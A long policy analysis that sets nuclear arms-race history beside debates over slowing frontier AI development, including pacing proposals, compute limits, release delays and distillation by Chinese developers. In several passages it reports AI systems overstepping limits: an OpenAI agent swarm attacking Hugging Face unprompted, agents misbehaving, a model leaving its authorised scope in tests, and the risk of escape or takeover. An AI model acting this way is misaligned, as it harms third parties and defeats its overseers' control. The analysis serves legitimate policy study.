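The nuclear arms race is the best-documented case of a leader developing new weapons to stay ahead and a rival then acquiring them. The dates below come from *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975) and *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016).

| Weapon | First American test | First Soviet test | Lag |
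| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb of several megatons or more | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | August 1968 | Summer 1973 | 5 years |

These lags are much longer than those of open AI models, and they don't by themselves show that the American tests caused the Soviet ones.

### McNamara's thesis

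The American defence secretary Robert McNamara gave the best-known explanation of the race in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He argued that because weapons take years to build, each side prepares for the worst the other might plausibly have by then. The other sees these preparations and does the same. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) quotes his claim that even "realistically potential actions" by one side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side".

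McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967)). Both countries would have spent a great deal without becoming safer. Paul Warnke, later President Carter's arms control director, went further and warned that building too much would leave America with "not greater but less true national security".

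McNamara didn't always follow his own reasoning. In December 1962 he advised President Kennedy to buy twice as many strategic weapons as America needed. In the 1967 speech, he announced a smaller missile defence, supposedly against China. By then, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons. McNamara (1967) said in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* that 400 of them could have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

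### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, had begun to describe this process mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, then

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *r*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *s*

The numbers *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The numbers *m* and *n* measure fatigue, which slows a country's arming as its own arms become more expensive. The numbers *r* and *s* measure grievances, which make a country arm even when its rival has no arms.

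Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which the countries would stop:

*x* = (*nr* + *as*) / (*mn* − *ab*)

*y* = (*br* + *ms*) / (*mn* − *ab*)

If *mn* is greater than *ab*, fatigue outweighs the reactions and the countries' arms settle at these levels. If *ab* is greater and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

For example, suppose that *m* = 3, *n* = 2, *r* = 1 and *s* = 2, that time is in years, and that both countries start with no arms. Then *mn* is 6. With weak reactions of *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, *ab* is 2. With *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, as in Middlebury's college exercise *Assignment 3* (2024), *ab* is 12.

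| | Arms after 1 year (*x*, *y*) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak reactions (*mn* > *ab*) | 0.6, 1.3 | 1.0, 1.9 | 1.0, 2.0 |
| Strong reactions (*mn* < *ab*) | 2.6, 2.8 | 29.9, 30.1 | 231.6, 231.7 |

Restraint by one country lowers arms only partly. If the first country in the stable example gave up its grievance (*r* = 0), its own arms would settle at 0.5 instead of 1, and its rival's at 1.5 instead of 2. The rival would keep three quarters of its arms, mostly because it has its own grievance, which plays a role similar to homegrown progress in the catch-up model for AI.

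There is little evidence that real countries follow these equations closely. Richardson thought the exponential growth of European military spending before 1914 supported them. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that spending could grow in the same way if each country had purely domestic reasons to arm, or if both were reacting to a third country. India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 were one of the better fits, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Similarly, a steady lag between AI developers isn't enough to show that one is copying the other, because it can also arise without copying.

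### Multiple warheads

The closest parallel to the ratchet objection is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965 as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. It was also a cheap way to stay ahead. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads they carried.

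In June 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators he was confident that America would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the new arms agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the totals at 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs the next summer and deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

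Soviet missiles were also bigger, so they could carry more warheads. As early as 1969, the American arms control agency calculated that 400 of the largest could carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for every American land-based missile. Putting multiple warheads on each missile, an invention meant to preserve America's lead, could therefore help the Soviet Union more than the United States.

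MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

Kissinger came to regret the decision. On 3 December 1974 he told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes this and places the briefing in Vladivostok, but he probably spoke after the summit there, which took place on 23 and 24 November (*Joint U.S.-Soviet Statement*, 1974). In 1979 he told the Senate that "we would both be better off" if both countries could have avoided developing and testing MIRVs.

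A ban on MIRVs had some support while it was still practical. Satellites or radar could detect flight tests, but after enough successful tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, therefore proposed freezing both MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon wouldn't let him present this to the Soviet Union. In 1970 the White House offered a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, and demanded inspections that it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any MIRVs, proposed a ban that allowed testing.

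It is unclear whether American restraint would have prevented Soviet MIRVs. The CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet programme in June 1969, and no one knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's proposal. Kissinger saw American MIRVs as a reaction to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year. The case is strong evidence that a technical lead can disappear sooner than the leader expects, but weaker evidence that the follower would not have built the weapon if the leader had stopped.

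### The hydrogen bomb decision

The debate over the hydrogen bomb was more directly about whether the country in the lead could safely hold back. After the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to develop a bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The eight advisers who met on 29 and 30 October 1949 thought a determined effort would probably succeed within five years, but they all opposed making the bomb.

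They knew that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway. Six of them argued that an American programme would not deter it, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet attack. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought America could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would succeed sooner or later, so holding back would at best make America a second-class power. President Truman ordered the bomb's development in January 1950.

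The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of America's nuclear weapons laboratories, later worked out what would have happened if the United States had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb. In the scenario he considered most probable, the United States waits until August 1953, when the Soviet Union tests a smaller bomb that uses some fusion. The United States then starts a crash programme and tests a full hydrogen bomb in 1955 or 1956. The Soviet Union develops its own later than it really did, because no American test in 1952 has shown that such a bomb works.

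In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still succeeds in November 1955 and the United States follows in April 1956. The United States would have been behind for five months, when it had about 3,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200.

York's argument that restraint would have been safe is convincing, although he assumes that American designers would have solved the main technical problem just as quickly if they had started later. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to control of the weapon, but was worth trying because the possible benefit was very large and the drawbacks small.

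### Wohlstetter and the critics

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied that there had been a spiral at all. In Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, but No "Race"*, he compared American strategic forces with their earlier peaks:

| Measure | Peak compared with the later level |
| --- | --- |
| Annual budget, adjusted for inflation | Nearly 3 times the 1974 level |
| Total explosive energy | 2.5 times the 1972 level |
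| Area the weapons could destroy | Nearly 2 times the 1972 level |
| Number of warheads, including those for defence | 1.3 times the 1972 level |

In 1974 dollars, the strategic budget exceeded $19 billion in three of the years between 1956 and 1961 but had fallen to $6.77 billion by 1974. Wohlstetter thought people missed this decline because they noticed when the military bought new weapons but not when it retired old ones, such as nearly 1,500 medium bombers of a single type.

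He also disputed that American planners usually overestimated Soviet forces. Of 51 forecasts that two defence secretaries gave Congress, 49 had midpoints that turned out too low. And overestimating a rival doesn't have to lead to overbuilding. McNamara decided against building a heavy missile defence because Soviet offensive forces were large and could grow further.

These figures are good evidence against an ever-rising arms budget, but they don't show that capability stopped rising. In the mid-1950s, planners expected half of America's intercontinental missiles to land outside a circle of 28 to 80 square miles. By 1974 Wohlstetter put that area at tenths of a square mile. Missiles had become far more accurate while the budget fell, just as an AI model of a given ability becomes cheaper to train. His count of warheads also ends in 1972, when the United States was still deploying MIRVs.

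Greater accuracy did allow a smaller warhead to destroy the same target with less damage around it. Wohlstetter estimated that potential fallout had fallen by about half since 1960. Technical progress can therefore make a weapon both more effective and less indiscriminate.

Other critics accept that the superpowers competed but doubt that one side's restraint would have slowed the other. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up". The United States stopped adding land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054, while the 1972 arms agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,607. But over the same period the United States was fitting its missiles with multiple warheads that could be aimed separately (MIRVs), so it had not really stopped building up.

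Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) revived Wohlstetter's criticism in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's (2021) summary, they argued that critics of American weapons almost always call them unnecessary and predict that they will provoke an opponent, which would make the United States responsible for the race.

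Other critics look for domestic causes. According to Smith, the political scientist Dieter Senghaas thought arms programmes followed each country's own priorities rather than its rival's. In 1974 Congressman Les Aspin said the Pentagon's real competition was between the Army and the Navy. The MIRV programme partly fits this view, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed McNamara to speed it up despite his opposition. Wohlstetter replied that officials also compete with other departments for money and often lose, so rivalry inside a government doesn't have to raise spending. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the Army and the Navy, except that no government sets their combined budget.

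### Reacting to a rival and inheriting its work

Writers on AI disagree about how useful the nuclear comparison is. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* and Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* have titles that echo nuclear history, and both argue that racing is self-defeating. Toner rejects nuclear nonproliferation as a model because AI capabilities soon become cheap to reach.

For the ratchet objection, the most important difference between the nuclear and AI races is how the rival catches up. In McNamara's account, the Soviet Union arms because it fears American weapons, and it has to build its own. An AI follower can use the leader's outputs and methods even if it doesn't fear the leader, so a French company could benefit from an American discovery as easily as a Chinese company could.

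Nuclear followers also benefited from some of the leaders' work. *Notes on Dark Sun* includes a Soviet physicist's recollection of finding about 10,000 pages of secret reports, mostly American, in the safes of the Soviet atomic espionage department. York's point about the 1952 test, like the one about OpenAI's o1, is that rivals learn what is possible from a demonstration. But the Soviet Union still needed uranium, factories and years of work for its first bomb, and more material for each one after that, whereas copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing.

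A leader's secrecy can reduce what followers inherit, but it may also increase fear, because a rival that can't see what the leader has will assume the worst. The physicist George Rathjens argued in 1969 that curtailing the arms race required reducing uncertainty about the adversary. AI companies could partly avoid this trade-off by publishing what their models can do without explaining how they built them.

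The nuclear comparison understates the ratchet in one respect, because followers in AI may give their models away. The Soviet Union kept control of its hydrogen bombs, so the danger came mainly from two governments that could deter each other. That is why Oppenheimer's committee could rely on America's existing bombs. An older AI model is no such protection against a newer one, and nobody can threaten to retaliate against an anonymous person who has downloaded a model.

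### Commercial demand and verification

Richardson included a fatigue term partly because warheads bring in no revenue. A better AI model attracts customers and investors who help pay for the next one, so fatigue slows AI developers less. In the stable example above, reducing the fatigue coefficient *m* from 3 to anything below 1 would start a spiral even though neither side had become more afraid. Commercial demand would also keep the leaders advancing even if they had no foreign rival. Ending the rivalry between America and China would therefore slow AI less than ending the Cold War slowed the building of nuclear weapons.

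Verification is also harder in some ways, because training runs take place inside buildings rather than in the open like missile tests. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the site or to records of what the chips had done, and the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections as too intrusive.

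### Lessons that carry over

The MIRV case suggests acting before a new method has proved itself. A ban would have been easiest to check before the tests succeeded, and McCloy, who chaired Nixon's advisory committee on arms control, doubted that either side would give MIRVs up later. In AI, the equivalent would be acting before a leader shows that a dangerous approach works, rather than when a follower is about to publish its version. That moment is hard to recognise because few people can tell in advance which methods will matter.

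Partial limits can also redirect a race. The 1972 agreements restricted missile defences and the number of missile launchers but not MIRVs, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A limit on the size of AI training runs might similarly push developers to improve their algorithms or have models compute for longer before each answer. Algorithms spread to followers more easily than chips do.

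Nuclear history also counts against Anthropic's claim that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 because it was behind, and Kieninger writes that its leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. In 1973 the United States proposed a deal that would have let it keep MIRVs on its land-based missiles while stopping Soviet tests of them. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev rejected the proposal.

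York's argument depended on America noticing a Soviet advance in time and being able to restart its own programme. An AI leader that slowed down but kept its chips and staff could also restart, probably within months instead of years. A rival's advance might be harder to notice, because a company can use a new model privately before announcing it, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't hide a hydrogen bomb explosion.

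## What would happen to followers if the leaders slowed

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, or they might carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis is the most detailed attempt to work out which would happen. The author estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. From this, the author concludes that America could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, perhaps even without an agreement with China.

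ChinaTalk concludes that the effect on America's lead over China depends on the kind of slowdown. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead kept building at full speed but released each finished model later, the lead would probably last and might grow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Delaying releases is not pacing, since capabilities inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

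### What followers would keep and what they would lose

tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote on 1 December about a slowdown among American companies with no Chinese deal, which they call the "Domestic-first Plan A". They think the important question is how large the gap would be during such a slowdown, not how large it is today. Their division of Chinese capabilities into homegrown and leader-derived parts helps to answer it, because a slowdown would affect each part differently. The effects in this table are inferences from how each part works:

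| What followers rely on | If leaders build more slowly | If leaders only release later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own staff, data and Chinese chips | No change | No change |
| Smuggled or rented American chips | No change | No change |
| Distillation | Less to gain as the gap closes | Newer outputs arrive months later |
| Training tasks bought from leaders' suppliers | Fewer new ones | Little change, as leaders still order them |
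| Spies and returning researchers | Less that is new to report | More to report about unreleased models |
| American models as research assistants | Assistants improve more slowly | Newer assistants arrive months later |

A follower could therefore have benefited a lot from the leaders and still not slow down when they do. If most of that benefit came from smuggled chips, the follower would keep advancing.

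Estimates of the shares are rough. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a breakdown of where its capabilities came from. *America First* used it to support the suggestion that slowing only American models might be enough, but its author didn't know how confident Leech was in the numbers. The author suggested regularly measuring how much of each foreign model depends on what American models can publicly do.

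The share of followers' progress that comes from leaders can look large or small, depending on how ChinaTalk's figures are used. Drafting closes about half of the gap that would otherwise exist, but it accounts for a smaller share of total progress since GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 45 months before December 2026, so a follower that trails by 6.5 months has covered 38.5 months of progress. Without drafting, it would have covered about 31.5. By this measure, drafting accounts for only 18 percent of what Chinese developers have achieved since GPT-4. This understates the leaders' contribution, because it counts some methods that leaders published years ago as homegrown.

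### How much time a slowdown could gain

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability growth so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

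He also wrote that America's ability to slow down "will be limited by the lead" its companies have over authoritarian countries (quoted in Zhuang, *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, 2026). In his second essay he put the lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It isn't obvious how a lead that size could allow a delay of one or two years.

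Suppose the leaders would reach a critical level in 12 months at their present speed. A follower that kept its present speed would get there 6.5 months later, in month 18.5. If it lost the whole benefit of drafting, it would trail by about 13.5 months and get there in month 25.5. The real date should fall between these two, since followers would keep learning from the leaders as long as the leaders stayed ahead.

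| Leaders' speed | Time gained | Leaders arrive | Followers arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three quarters | 4 months | Month 16 | Month 18.5 to 25.5 |
| Half | 12 months | Month 24 | Month 18.5 to 25.5 |
| One third | 24 months | Month 36 | Month 18.5 to 25.5 |

If the leaders slowed to three quarters of their present speed, they would stay ahead in either case but gain only four months. If they slowed enough to gain a year, whether they stayed ahead would depend on how much drafting matters. Slowing enough to gain two years would let China get there first unless something else held it back. The table assumes that Chinese developers would keep adding chips and improving their methods as fast as before, which the November limits on renting chips may prevent.

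Amodei relies on more than the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against model theft, along with the chip controls and anti-distillation measures that Anthropic proposed in *2028*. thezvi thinks Amodei underestimates the American lead, especially if the question is whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. If so, the leaders could slow down for longer than the table suggests.

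### Limits on computing power

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to set companies back less than they seem to, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose 3.25 months of lead. Giving up three quarters would lose them 6.5 months, the whole measured lead. Followers would have less to copy as they got closer, so they might not quite catch up. ChinaTalk's conclusion seems right for a cut of about half but doubtful for a much deeper one.

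Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, would cap the computing power that companies use for research but let them keep selling AI as before. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, making its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On these estimates, research speed grows with about the square root of computing power. An American company that cut its research computing power to twice its Chinese rival's would therefore still be about 1.4 times as fast, and could use the rest for safety and security.

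Parrack thinks America could run far more models than China even if the two countries' models became equally good, as Heim also argued. If China used half of its computing power for research and one American company used the same amount, America would have 17 times as much left for other work as China. If four American companies each used that amount, America would have 14 times as much left. This advantage would matter in the economy or in a war, but it would not limit what people can do with a free model.

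Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not slow a developer down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. The argument seems plausible for a company that keeps having to stop, but it is less clear that a mild slowdown would have prevented the incidents.

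China could reduce the American advantage by combining its companies' chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading American company then has at most twice as much computing power as the Chinese project, so halving its research to be careful would leave it with no advantage. But the scenario assumes a smaller gap between the countries than Parrack does.

### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

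Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would block the training or use of models that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic already voluntarily waits 14 days.

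A waiting period slows fast development much more than slow development. If a company takes a year to build each generation of models with the help of the last, a 90-day wait adds about 25 percent to that time. If AI does all the research and a generation takes 30 days, the same wait extends it to 120 days, four times as long. The rule would therefore slow the leaders only a little today, but a great deal if their models could build their own successors.

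There is no agreed way to measure compliance. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list what else is missing: companies would have to choose a standard, someone would have to check that they kept to it, and the government would have to remove legal barriers and make the standard binding on companies that refused. Leicht warns that if one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". Followers would also still have the defector's new outputs to learn from.

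Amodei proposes to address the checking problem by putting outside evaluators inside each company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this in September and OpenAI followed, but thezvi says neither has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

Some people would slow less for now, and others would go much further. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend preparing the tools for pacing through steps that would do little harm if the danger is exaggerated. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

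### Holding back finished models

ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the gap for unreleased American models, so a Chinese model seven months behind the best released model would be nine months behind the best model in existence.

Suppose the leaders keep each model private for another six months. If followers can advance only by learning from released models, everything they do happens six months later. If they copy nothing, they carry on as before and almost catch up with what the public can use:

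| Followers' lag behind | Now | After the delay, if they depend on releases | After the delay, if they copy nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The best released model | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| The best model in existence | 9 months | 15 months | 9 months |

In either case, followers get no closer to the best model in existence, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or widen. If followers copied nothing, the gap would appear to narrow in public rankings, and politicians might then demand an end to the delay.

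Delaying releases would help people worried about open models only to the extent that followers depend on those releases. If they do, each new capability would reach the public six months later, giving defenders with private access six more months to prepare. The leaders would lose sales during the delay, although ChinaTalk points out that the money wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese companies.

Companies that delayed releasing their most capable models could still use them to build the next ones. A release delay therefore does little to reduce the risk of an AI escaping its developer's control, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. His proposed law avoids this problem by letting regulators block training and internal use as well as releases.

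The unreleased model would also be worth more to a thief. If followers depend on releases, a stolen copy would advance them 15 months at once, and they could publish it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if another state can steal it overnight, and thinks pacing would give companies time to secure their models. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, Diario TI reports. A delay without such security work could do more harm than good.

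### How followers could keep going

If the leaders slowed, followers could still train on the millions of Claude exchanges they have already collected. They could also train on newer outputs for as long as the leaders sold access to models better than the followers' own. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. This supply would last for months, but training on it could not take followers far beyond the models that produced it.

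Followers could also put more effort into their own research, as ByteDance has done, but a shortage of money and chips would limit them. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that American chips will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Better enforcement of the chip rules could lower that share, which would leave Chinese developers with even less computing power.

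The Chinese government could help the companies by funding them or pooling their chips, but it might also slow them down. When Z.ai's co-founder said in June that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year, ChinaTalk asked whether Beijing would license such a model, restrict it or allow its release. The US government had responded to Mythos by requiring companies, in practice, to seek approval for their best models.

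Beijing's first response to pacing was hostile, but China might still join a slowdown that America began alone. The Foreign Ministry called Amodei's September essay "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Zhuang argues that they objected mostly to Amodei's plans for containing China. Others in China's technology and policy circles have doubted his motives or whether pacing could work, though some influential experts have privately shown interest in it. Singer thinks the official position could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

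AI-driven research is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose a leader is three generations ahead of a follower and both learn to build a new generation in 30 days, but the leader must wait 90 days before using each one. In 120 days the leader completes one generation and the follower four, so the follower catches up. If the follower's shortage of chips makes its research 1.9 times slower, as Parrack's figure suggests, catching up takes about 11 months, but the leader would still eventually lose its lead unless it could relax the 90-day wait.

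A follower may not be able to run such a loop so soon. The AI Futures Project estimates that multiplying the number of excellent researchers by 1,000 would speed up progress only 25-fold, because they would all need computing power for their experiments. Chinese researchers told the Hindustan Times that companies reliant on distillation won't have the sophisticated infrastructure that AI may need to build its own successors. Still, a slowdown looks much safer before followers can automate their research than afterwards.

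### Whether followers slowed in 2026

Leading developers held back several times in 2026, though usually by restricting a model rather than building more slowly. The June entry below comes from Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Associated Press and Reuters reported OpenAI's measures.

| Date | What happened | What it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
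| April | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Access |
| June | The American government barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone | Access |
| August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th | Development |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with tools on its most capable models | Development |
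| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Access |
| November | Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Development |
| November | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Access |

Followers didn't obviously slow down in the summer. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blog post that ChinaTalk published in translation, notes that many Chinese models with scores close to Fable 5's appeared only after Anthropic released it in early June. The blogger thought their progress was accelerating, though he put Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max a full generation behind Fable 5.

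This order of events is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and a large training run takes about three months, so most of the work must have come before Fable 5. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's outputs only in the last stages of training, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time.

The evidence from the autumn was mixed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the best public closed model in November than Kimi K3 had in July, but by the end of November it was far behind on the revised Artificial Analysis index. Zhipu had postponed its next model, and DeepSeek was having trouble because the leaders hid their models' reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware. Those problems began around the time of the pauses, but better safeguards against distillation and tighter chip rules explain them more directly.

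The leaders as a group hardly slowed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest run. While OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Chinese developer that wanted a better model to learn from still had several. The year is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if every leader slowed.

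Anthropic's delay is also too small to show up in the scores, since six weeks of progress adds only about 1.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. That may be true, but because the delay matters mainly in relation to those rivals, it is better evidence about competition between American companies than about China.

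Any effect on followers would also take a long time to appear. If Anthropic's next model needs six months of training and testing, it will be ready in early July 2027 instead of late May. A follower that then spends three months training on its outputs would finish in October instead of late August. By then OpenAI or Google will probably have released another model worth copying, and the follower may have gained or lost chips for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.
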